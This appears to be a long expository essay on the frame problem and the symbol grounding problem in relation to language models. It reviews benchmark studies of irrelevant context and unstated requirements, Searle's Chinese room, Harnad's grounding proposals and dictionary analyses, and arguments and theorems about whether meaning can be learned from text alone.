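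Suppose Ana picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than the rest. She has 70 apples, but a careless solver might subtract the five. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues tested models on arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues used similar problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) and called them "NoOp" problems because the added statement requires no operation.

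Those findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models can be much harder to distract. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant clauses to about 100 everyday questions, such as a mention that a couch had a light grey fabric cover. These clauses shifted the choices of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by at most 2.3 percentage points. But the colour of a couch is easier to ignore than an irrelevant number in an arithmetic problem, because the solver expects to use the numbers given.

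### Noticing an unstated requirement

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 includes a more tempting detail. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, overlooking that this would leave the car behind. The robot in Dennett's story made a similar mistake when it overlooked that the bomb would come along.

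Li and colleagues point out that the right answer can also be misleading. A model might recommend driving because it has accounted for the need to have the car there, or because it always treats driving as the safe choice. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each question, an unstated requirement rules out the convenient option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. For instance, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. Human raters checked every pair before any model was tested on it.

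The table shows how often some of the models chose the more demanding option, such as driving. A perfect model would choose it 100% of the time when the requirement applies and 0% when it doesn't.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
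| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it also applied requirements that weren't there. The comparison slightly overstates how well people do, because the raters' own agreement determined which questions stayed in the test. The models missed few requirements on most kinds of question. They did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as with the car. They answered those questions correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with 92% or more on the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

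A further experiment shows how the mistake happens. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. The distance shouldn't matter, since the car has to be there in any case. But all seven moved towards driving as the distance grew, in nearly the same pattern as when the question was about getting to a coffee shop. Roughly:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

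Here s(d) measures how strongly the model prefers walking at distance d, and δ is a negative number that stays about the same at every distance. If a model's preference for walking to a coffee shop 100 metres away is 6 and δ is −3, its preference for walking to a car wash at the same distance is 3, so it still prefers to walk. Six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They seem to have weighed the need for the car against the short distance, although the need for the car alone determines the right answer.

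General advice to be careful barely helped. Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions, such as to think step by step or to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved the difference score, by 0.04. Listing conditions made GPT-5.4 more likely to apply requirements that weren't there. This is the qualification problem again, since anyone who looks for conditions can always find more. Stating the particular requirement helped more, and improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points. The model could often use the requirement once it was in the prompt.

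*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out but include numbers that invite calculation, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues kept the requests that had made a strong model fail, so the results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Extra instructions helped considerably, but because every request in the collection is impossible, an instruction that made models refuse more of everything would also appear to help.

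Their most useful finding is that models often identified the problem but proceeded anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases and avoided the trap in only 27.1%. When Wu and colleagues asked about such cases again without the distracting task, the models could often state the relevant fact. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap inside smaller models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activations, to predict whether proposed answers to planning questions were valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own judgements.

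In these cases the model has the knowledge, or at least some trace of it, but doesn't use it when it matters. This failure is much closer to the relevance problem than a failed planning task is, and Dennett's walking encyclopedia failed in the same way. Neither study of unstated requirements included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. The failures don't support Fodor's view that no computation could find what is relevant, because the same models identified most of the requirements in Li and colleagues' test.

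### A benchmark named after both problems

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Shoko Oka tried to test models directly on the two classical problems. Oka gave one prompt for each problem to 12 models, one of them in two versions, and ran each prompt five times. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, on six criteria worth ten points each.

The frame prompt gives the model the role of a city guide and lists ten facts, including an old café, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and mimosa flowers in bloom. The model has to decide which facts affect the route to the library and suggest a route. The model is then told that the path near the café has closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 53.6 out of 60. GPT-4o scored 47.0 and Claude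 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small models scored 10 or less.

The closed path in this prompt tests whether a model revises its plan, though the model is told outright what has changed. The prompt doesn't test the logical frame problem, because the model never has to work out what an action leaves unchanged. It doesn't test the relevance problem either, because someone has already cut the candidate facts down to ten. Dennett's R2D1, which ran out of time deducing irrelevant implications, could have sorted a list that short. Because the prompt contains no map, the grader can't tell which route is correct and can judge only whether the answer sounds sensible.

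For the grounding problem, the prompt introduces an unknown object, a "kluben", that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model must imagine a story about klubens, describe what their emotions would be like, and explain how their warmth relates to their absorbing light. The scoring criteria include creativity and style. Again o3 came first, with 56.6. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a very small model, scored 50.2 and beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 48.4.

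This test doesn't measure grounding as Harnad meant it, because klubens don't exist and the word has nothing to connect to. The model learns the word only through other words, such as "warm" and "soft", and whether those mean anything to the model is in dispute. A system could write a charming and consistent story about klubens even if no word meant anything to it. The small Llama model's high score suggests that the test mostly measures fluent writing.

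The scores are weak evidence even about that, because there was only one grader and some of the small models gave exactly the same answer all five times, which makes their five trials equivalent to one. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to both problems. We learn far more about the frame problem from the planning and car-wash studies, and almost nothing about grounding from the kluben scores.

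### Long software work

Software development tests the same abilities over days of work. A programmer who changes one part of a program must keep the rest working, and the change may affect code thousands of lines away that nobody mentioned. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can sustain engineering work for days.

Nobody can list in advance which lines of a large program matter to each change, so the model has to find most of them itself. This is good evidence against the view that such systems can use relevant facts only after a person has picked them out, but it doesn't show how the systems find those facts.

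But relevant facts are unusually easy to find in code. They are all written down, and searching for a function's name finds the places that use it. The compiler, which translates the code into a form that a computer can run, rejects many mistakes, and automatic tests can expose others. An agent can therefore make a change, see what breaks and repair it, without having to foresee every side effect. Dennett's robot had only one attempt, and someone who asks about the car wash may act on the first answer. Success with software is weaker evidence about situations like these, where the model has to think of the right fact beforehand and nothing prompts it to.

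## The symbol grounding problem

A system can answer questions about spoons and cars correctly even if the words "spoon" and "car" mean nothing to it. Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that words mean nothing to computer programs. In 1990 Harnad took up the argument and asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine.

### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to some researchers' claim that a program written by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one of Searle's examples, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program answers no, although the story never says so.

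In the Chinese room thought experiment, Searle imagines doing the work of a program that answers questions about stories, using English rules to match Chinese symbols by shape. He doesn't know that the symbols he receives contain background knowledge about restaurants, a story and some questions, or that those he returns are the answers. He has everything the computer has but doesn't understand a word of the story, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

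The systems reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, and that Searle is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. He added that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, since we can also describe digestion as information processing.

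These answers are weaker than the original argument. Memorising the rules shows that the English-speaking Searle doesn't understand Chinese, which nobody had disputed. Something going on inside him might still understand it, because a part can have properties that the whole person lacks. The comparison with the stomach doesn't help much, since nobody has found a way to interpret a stomach's output as sensible answers to questions.

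The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs to perceive and act. Searle pointed out that its proponents already concede that handling symbols is not enough for understanding, because they add a causal connection to the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. Searle's thought experiment assumes that everything important happens after the camera has turned the scene into symbols, an assumption Harnad drops in his proposal.

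### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad began by defining a symbol system as a set of physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as scratches on paper or states of a computer, and explicit rules for combining and recombining them based only on their shapes. The rules are themselves made of tokens. The whole system must also have a consistent interpretation, in which tokens stand for things and strings of tokens describe situations. McCarthy's advice taker, with sentences such as at(I, desk), fits this definition. A thermostat doesn't fit because, although it behaves as if it were following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it contains no tokens that state the rule.

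People can interpret a symbol system that understands nothing, just as they can read a shopping list. Harnad asked how the system's symbols could have intrinsic meaning, that is, meaning for the system itself.

Harnad illustrated the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would look up one string of unfamiliar characters, find only more of them, and never learn what any of them mean. He thought this version was difficult but perhaps not hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes by relying on a first language and their knowledge of what people tend to write about.

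In the other version, you have to learn Chinese from the dictionary as your *first* language. Harnad thought this was impossible and much closer to the situation of a purely symbolic program. He added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not help. Developers have since tried something close to this by training text-only models on trillions of tokens.

Defenders of symbolic AI usually answered that symbols get their meaning when we connect the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad objected that this answer treats the connection as something engineers could add after finishing the thinking part, by attaching a camera. To use the word "horse", a system must be able to distinguish horses, at any angle and in any light, from everything else that looks like them. Harnad thought that explaining this ability was almost the same task as explaining cognition.

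### Horses, stripes and zebras

Harnad's own proposal builds symbols up from the senses. It starts from the difference between telling things apart and naming them.

A system can use iconic representations to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. An iconic representation is an internal copy that preserves the shape of what reaches the senses, such as the outline a horse casts on the retina. The system can lay one copy over another and measure the mismatch without knowing what either one shows.

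Iconic representations can't support naming, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. Some views of a horse look much like views of a mule. To name a horse, the system needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the system might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features by guessing names and adjusting its weights when a guess was wrong.

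Even then, "horse" is only a response that the system makes when horses are present. Harnad compared an iconic representation to the image in a camera, which means nothing to the camera. The name becomes a proper symbol only when the system can combine it with others to describe things. If the system has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience, it can take in a new word by description:

zebra = horse & stripes

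Someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one on sight from the description "striped horse". The new word needs no sensory training of its own, because it inherits its grounding from the words that define it. The Chinese dictionary entry for "zebra" also reads, in effect, "striped horse".

The learned features depend on which mistakes the learner has had to correct. A child who has met only horses and stones may well call a donkey a horse. Harnad accepted that such features are always provisional, and borrowed an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might learn "gold" from a shiny yellow metal, discover that some of it is fool's gold, and look for better features. Harnad said that "gold" would have been the right word all along for what they were trying to pick out. But if the word meant real gold even while their feature detectors also picked out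 fool's gold, something besides the detectors must have fixed what it referred to, and Harnad's proposal doesn't explain what.

### How few words need direct grounding

If new words can inherit their grounding, a learner needs to connect only some words directly to the world. We can work out which ones for a dictionary of seven words, ignoring grammatical words such as "not" and "or".

| Word | Definition |
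|---|---|
| dark | not light |
| light | not dark |
| striped | both dark and light |
| horse | an animal to ride |
| ride | to be on a horse |
| animal | a horse or the like |
| zebra | a striped horse |

We can draw this dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define:

```
dark ⇄ light
dark → striped ← light
ride ⇄ horse ⇄ animal
striped → zebra ← horse
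```

Suppose U is the set of words you already know. After one round of looking things up, you know:

R(U) = U ∪ {v : every word that defines v is in U}

Each round, you keep the words you know and add every word whose definition you now fully understand. If you start with "horse" and "dark", the first round adds "light", "ride" and "animal", the second adds "striped", and the third adds "zebra". Two words are therefore enough, but one is not, because "dark" and "light" define each other, "horse" and "ride" define each other, and these two circles have no word in common. The choice of words also matters. If you start with "ride" and "dark", you never learn "horse", because you need "animal" to learn "horse" and "horse" to learn "animal".

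*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues, 2008) proved that in any dictionary, a set of words is enough to learn all the others if and only if it contains at least one word from every circle of definitions. If you know none of the words in a circle, you can't learn any of them from the dictionary, because each is defined using another that you would have to learn first. If you know a word in every circle, the remaining words contain no circles, so there is always another one you can learn.

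Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, again including Harnad, applied this to four real dictionaries in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014). They first removed every word that appears in no definition, then every word used only in the definitions of the removed words, and so on. In the toy dictionary, this removes "zebra" and then "striped". They called what remained the kernel and searched it for the smallest set of words that breaks every circle.

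| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Smallest set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Someone who already knew the right 373 words could, in principle, learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary by looking them up. Each dictionary has a huge number of these smallest sets, just as "light" could have replaced "dark" in the toy example. The figures for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the minimum because finding the exact minimum takes too much computing time. The analysis also ignored word order and used only the first meaning of each word.

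On average, people learn the words in the kernel earlier than other words and use them more often, as we would expect if the other words depended on them. But the differences are modest, and most of the kernel is no more concrete than the rest of the dictionary, so the kernel does not consist simply of names for things we can point to.

Knowing where to find a word's definition also doesn't guarantee being able to apply the word. Blondin Massé and colleagues use a toy dictionary that defines both "apple" and "tomato" as "red fruit". Their procedure counts both words as learned, but a learner with only these definitions could not tell an apple from a tomato. Real definitions are more precise but still approximate. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues think people almost certainly don't ground one small set of words and learn all the others by definition. They expect people to mix definitions with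 direct experience throughout life, and insist only that some words must come from experience at the start.

### Words, actions and feeling

Harnad also proposed a test for grounding, based on Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in a written conversation. *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* (Harnad, 1994) compares several versions. In T2, the machine is a pen pal whose letters nobody could tell from a person's, even over a lifetime. In T3, it must also be indistinguishable from a person in what it can do with the things its words are about, so it has to be a robot.

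Harnad thought T2 was too weak, both because of the Chinese room and because we would become suspicious of a pen pal who could never comment on anything we enclosed with our letters, such as a photograph. Multimodal models can now discuss photographs, but Harnad meant any object, presented to any of the senses. A pen pal that accepts only text and images could not tell us how an enclosed biscuit tastes. No current robot is close to passing T3, which would require a lifetime of ordinary human activity.

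Harnad thought T3 applied the same standard to machines that people apply to each other. People have always judged that others have minds from what they say and do, and for most of history they knew almost nothing about brains. So he did not require the machine to resemble a brain inside.

Passing T3 would show that a robot's symbols are grounded, but Harnad thinks they still might not mean anything to the robot. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), he describes meaning as a mixture of know-how and what it feels like to have that know-how. When you read a sentence in a language you know, you experience understanding it. A robot could have all the know-how without any experience, and Harnad doubts that anyone could explain why some beings with know-how also have experience.

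In a 2011 online debate, a commenter named Robinson objected that Searle's feelings about his own understanding were irrelevant. Harnad (2011) replied that what Searle lacks in the Chinese room is the feeling *of* understanding, which is different from having feelings *about* it. The Chinese room argument depends heavily on this point, because Searle knows that he doesn't understand Chinese by the fact that it doesn't feel to him as if he does. His report settles whether he understands if understanding requires such a feeling, but otherwise it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the system. The requirement also divides Harnad's problem into connecting words to things, which engineers can work on, and producing feeling, which no test of behaviour could establish in a robot.

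### The demand that nobody smuggle meaning in

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi (2005) thought that Harnad had not solved even the part about connecting words to things. Their "zero semantical commitment condition" requires a machine to develop the meanings of its symbols by itself. Its designers may give it sensors, motors and learning procedures, but they may not build in any meanings, and nobody may supply them from outside. Otherwise, they argued, a proposed solution assumes what it should explain.

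They judged eight proposals by this condition and rejected them all. Harnad's fails because of the network that learns to recognise horses. If people train it with corrections, they have already decided which pictures show horses. If it learns patterns without corrections, its designers still have to build in preferences about which patterns to look for, and someone has to check whether the patterns make sense.

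Another proposal involved Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT. A trainer showed it a green object, said "green", hid the object, and brought it back when Kismet made a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the trainer had supplied the connection between the word and the object, so the lesson differed little from uploading a table of words and their meanings. They also argued that Kismet had learned something like the object's proper name, because it would not apply the word to other green things.

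Rodney Brooks avoided the problem by building robots that respond directly to their surroundings without internal symbols. Taddeo and Floridi replied that this only postpones the problem, since such a robot would need symbols as soon as it began to use even a simple language.

The condition is so strict that children would fail it too. They are born ready to learn language, and adults who already speak one teach them. Taddeo and Floridi accepted this about children but said that we can't assume the same advantages for a machine without begging the question. That is fair if we are asking how meaning could arise where there was none before. But if we are asking whether the word "green" now means something to a particular robot, it doesn't settle the question that someone taught it the word, because someone taught us the word too. A language model clearly breaks the condition, since it learns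 from text by people who already knew what they meant. Language models therefore don't explain the origin of meaning, but their words may still mean something.

Taddeo and Floridi offered a solution of their own in 2007, and it met the objection that it failed their own condition.

### Whether the problem applies to neural networks

In 1990, Harnad argued that neural networks are not symbol systems because their patterns of connections don't combine and recombine by formal rules. In his view, this means we can interpret a single state of a network but not the network as a whole. He listed freedom from the symbol grounding problem among the advantages of networks. If we take this literally, the problem doesn't apply to language models, since they are neural networks.

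Harnad doesn't accept that conclusion. *Vector Grounding?* responds to philosophers who have restated the problem for the vectors inside language models, and it describes a model's calculations as manipulating symbols by their shape. That description fits the computer that runs the model. But in 1990 Harnad had warned that a computer can simulate a network without making the network itself a symbol system. If running on a digital computer were enough to make a network's states ungrounded symbols, the networks in his own proposal would have the same defect whenever engineers simulated them.

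We don't have to settle this to apply the dictionary argument to language models. The learner in that argument is a person, and Harnad denies that people are merely symbol systems. The person goes round in circles because they have only words to learn from. The argument is therefore a problem for any model trained only on text, whatever its mechanism. Similarly, the networks in Harnad's proposal can ground symbols because they receive sensory input, which a text-only network lacks. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) treats the lack of symbolic structure and the lack of grounding as separate criticisms of language models.

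### The frame problem as a symptom

Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, argued that a lack of grounding also causes the frame problem. He described a program that seems to know a lot about what is going on in a room. Then it gets an unfamiliar case and behaves as if everything in the room stops existing when a person leaves. Harnad thought such a blunder shows that the program never knew anything about rooms, and that we had read too much into a few sentences that fitted our interpretation.

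Optimists expected that a system given enough sentences would eventually make only the mistakes that people also make. Harnad made the testable prediction that ungrounded systems, which have no contact with the real world, would keep making mistakes that people don't make, however much text they had.

The logical frame problem counts against Harnad, because a program that uses successor state axioms can get the Yale shooting story right without any contact with guns or people. He could answer that this works only within the small world the designer has described.

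Language models provide a harder test. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad requires a grounded system to be able to act on things. By that standard, all language models are ungrounded, including those trained on images. Yet in the planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the tasks with random names, and even DeepSeek-R1, an older text-only model, solved about a quarter of them. Both models had to keep track of change to do so, and the names would have meant nothing to a human reader either.

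Missing grounding doesn't obviously explain mistakes on the car-wash question, although they look more like the blunders Harnad had in mind. A model that recommends walking to the car wash seems not to know what a car wash is for, but Wu and colleagues found that models that make such mistakes often have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. People also overlook things they know, and their words are grounded if anyone's are.

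Grounding would not remove the frame problem either, because a robot that had learned "bomb" and "wagon" by handling both would still have to think of the bomb in time. Harnad (2001) conceded a related point in an online discussion of the frame problem. He said that grounding is a different problem from inductive reasoning, and that the problem of inductive reasoning already arises among symbols alone.

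Evidence now counts against Harnad's 1993 claim as a prediction about what machines can do, because systems that he considers ungrounded keep track of change across long plans. He could reply that each success leads us to overinterpret the machine, and that its next blunder will show this. But if he explains every success this way and counts every blunder as evidence of missing grounding, no result could count against his view.

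## Arguments that text alone cannot supply meaning

In 1990 Harnad thought that nobody could learn a first language from text alone, however much of it they had. Thirty years later engineers were building systems that learned in just this way, and the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar claim about them. Their paper *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argues that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

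### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller call anything we can observe of language its form, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or the sounds of speech. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, where an intent is what someone uses an expression to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M between the set of expressions E and the set of intents I. M contains each pair (e, i) in which someone could use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want you to close the window, which is an object outside language. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects this definition with an older distinction between speaker meaning, which is what a person wants to convey on a particular occasion, and linguistic meaning, which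 a sentence keeps in every context. Bender and Koller think that text contains neither kind of meaning.

They argue that because a language model's training data contain only form, and meaning relates form to something else, predicting text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

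The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, because B has often said such things. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out how to use the sticks against the bear. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were no help.

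Unlike the man in Searle's Chinese room, the octopus is supposed to fail to converse convincingly, so evidence about what language models can do is directly relevant to the thought experiment.

### The failure that did not last

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but the bear message is no longer a fair test, because people have discussed it online for years and models have probably trained on the discussion. Models also do well on problems that nobody has discussed. Even the text-only DeepSeek-R1 solved about a quarter of the new planning tasks with random names. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, which is roughly what the octopus was trying to do. They also cite evidence that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

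The octopus had heard only two people chatting, while a language model has been trained on thousands of accounts of bears, sticks and people in danger. This difference weakens the story. If more text would have enabled the octopus to save A, it failed because it had heard too little, and the story doesn't show that text is inherently the wrong kind of evidence.

The other defence is that a good answer about bears does not require understanding. Bender has kept to this view. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call language models "synthetic text extruding machines", and she has long argued that readers supply the meaning because we are used to imagining a mind behind any text. This may be right, but the octopus story no longer supports it. The story was supposed to show that a system without meaning would fail, whereas this defence is compatible with any level of success.

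Bender and Koller's remaining argument rests on their definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation to intents, and a model has no access to intents, then it hasn't learned meaning. Someone who defines meaning differently can accept everything they say about training data and still reject their conclusion. Millière and Buckner argue more generally that researchers' assumptions about meaning determine which evidence they count as relevant, so two experts can study the same system and reach opposite verdicts. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues wrote that scepticism about future models "may be premature". It wasn't obvious to them that such models could ever understand language, but they knew of no conclusive reason why they couldn't.

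Bender and Koller's argument has a gap even if we accept their definition of meaning. Intents are not in the text, but they affect what people write, and we can often learn about a cause from its effects. Christopher Potts and Julian Michael both made this reply in 2020. People mostly write what they believe, avoid contradicting themselves and leave out what their readers already know. A good enough learner might use these habits to infer intents from text. How much it could infer is partly a mathematical question.

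### What a learner can work out from assertions

Bender and Koller's second example was a model that reads a huge number of computer programs but never sees one run. They doubted that it could learn what the programs do. One reply is that programmers write tests into their code. A program might contain the lines "x = 3" and "assert x == 3", where the second line stops the program unless x equals 3. Programmers usually write assertions that are true, so a model that reads enough of them could learn what "=" does.

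Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied how much a learner could get from assertions in the best case. Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context it chooses, rather than relying on the assertions that happen to appear in text. It always gets a correct answer, but it never learns what the value is.

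The learner has to emulate the language's semantics. For each expression, it can make any finite number of queries before writing down a representation of the expression. A second program, which can't make queries, then receives two of these representations and a context. It must always determine correctly whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

A language is "strongly transparent" if each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. For such a language, a learner that can ask whether two expressions are equal can always represent them in a way that lets a second program compare their values. In a language of sums, for example, the learner lists all strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2 and so on. To represent 2+6, it goes down the list and asks whether each string equals 2+6. The first yes is for "8", the ninth string, so it writes down 9. It also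 writes down 9 for 5+3, but 10 for 2+7. The second program only has to check whether two of these numbers are the same. Its answer is right in every context because the value of a sum doesn't depend on what surrounds it.

The learner now has only a list of which sums are equal, and nothing in that list connects "8" with the number of arms on an octopus.

Emulation can fail when values depend on context. In Merrill and colleagues' example, each program contains a number n and a function that checks whether n is less than M, a fixed number that the learner never sees and that may be infinite. The learner has to represent this function and the expression "True" so that a separate program can determine from these representations, for any n, whether the two have the same value.

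Suppose M is infinite. The learner tests n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and each time the answer is that the function equals "True". It has to stop testing at some point. If the largest number it tests is 1,000, it gets the same answers as it would if M were 1,001, so it produces the same representations. But when n is 2,000, the function is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. The second program gets the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. More tests don't help, because M could always be just above the largest n tested.

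The theorem is correct, but it is a weak basis for pessimism about language models. The impossibility depends on n having no upper limit and on the learner being allowed no errors. If n could never exceed a million, the learner could find out all it needs about M in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. People given only these answers would also fail. Real text also contains more than assertions of equality, and could state what M is.

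Merrill and colleagues don't prove anything about natural languages, but they expect English to be harder than code because the reference of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. Context dependence also doesn't guarantee failure, because a learner that knows M from the start can easily emulate the language.

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested whether language models can learn meaning from text. Models trained on assertions in an artificial language learned to emulate it when it was strongly transparent, meaning that what each expression denotes does not depend on context. They did worse when the language was minimally changed so that denotation did depend on context. The study also tested ordinary language models and found no signs that they represent referential opacity. Because of opacity, "Lois Lane believes that Superman can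 fly" can be true while "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false, although both names refer to the same man.

Those models are now several years old, and the best current ones handle context much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the planning tasks with random names, even though each name had only the value that the prompt gave it. The example of code has also changed, because post-training that runs a model's programs gives the model information about what code does that Bender and Koller's reader of programs never had.

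### Recovering entailment from text

A later theorem is more encouraging. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether the probabilities of texts reveal which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. "I have at least two cats" entails "I have at least one cat", but not the other way round.

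They begin with very simple writers, who pick at random from the sentences they believe true. Suppose a third of the writers have no cats, a third have one and a third have two, and the only sentences available are "I have no cats", "I have at least one cat" and "I have at least two cats". We look at the first two sentences each writer produces.

Anyone who starts with "at least two" must have two cats. Both "at least one" and "at least two" are true for them, so they are equally likely to write either one next. Each of these two-sentence texts has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. But someone who starts with "at least one" may have only one cat, in which case they can only repeat that sentence. "At least one" twice therefore has a probability of 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, while "at least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of 1/12.

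Merrill and colleagues prove that, for such writers in general, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when a writer who has written x is as likely to write y next as to repeat x. So someone who knew only these probabilities, and had never heard of cats, could tell which of the sentences entails the other.

Real people don't write like this, so the main theorem assumes writers who want to inform their readers without using more words than necessary. If w is what the writer believes about the world, the probability of adding y after x is proportional to:

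exp(α · I(y | x, w) − c(y))

I is how much new information y gives the reader, c(y) is the cost of writing y (its length, for example), and α is how strongly the writer cares about being informative. If x entails y, then y adds no information after x, and only its cost matters. The same is true when someone writes y twice. This leads to a test for entailment:

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability that someone writes x and stops. The equation compares the probability of adding y with the probability of stopping. Adding "I have a cat" after "I have two cats" is as redundant as saying "I have a cat" twice, so the two ratios are equal.

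In an erratum, Merrill and colleagues noted that the test can wrongly report entailment for rare pairs of sentences that almost contradict each other. They also prove, without relying on this model of writers, that any relation between the meanings of sentences can be recovered from the probabilities if each difference in that relation affects the probability of at least one text. The proof doesn't provide a method for recovering it.

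All of this assumes an ideal model that has every probability exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting alone would take about 10 billion sentences, about as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as much. A language model can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it hasn't seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of the time estimated the probabilities of such rare texts well enough.

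Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then ran the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They subtracted the logarithm of the right side of the equation from the logarithm of the left. In theory, the result should be close to zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't. On collections of ordinary English sentences, this score separated the two kinds of pairs well above chance, and it worked better for models that were better at predicting text. But entailed pairs generally got higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Only a few special constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or", followed the original theory.

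The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the preceding sentences entailed. These made up 0.2% to 1.9% of the text, depending on the source, but the theory predicts less than 0.01%. Some writers repeated a point for emphasis, such as a restaurant customer who complained about a lemon in their beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up or drew a conclusion.

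So text carries information about entailment, and models trained only to predict text pick up some of it. This counts against the claim that form contains no trace of meaning. But the researchers discovered that the test ran backwards only because they had sentence pairs that people had already labelled. Models have since improved a great deal, and Millière and Buckner report that leading ones match or exceed people on advanced mathematics benchmarks, which would be hard without recognizing what entails what.

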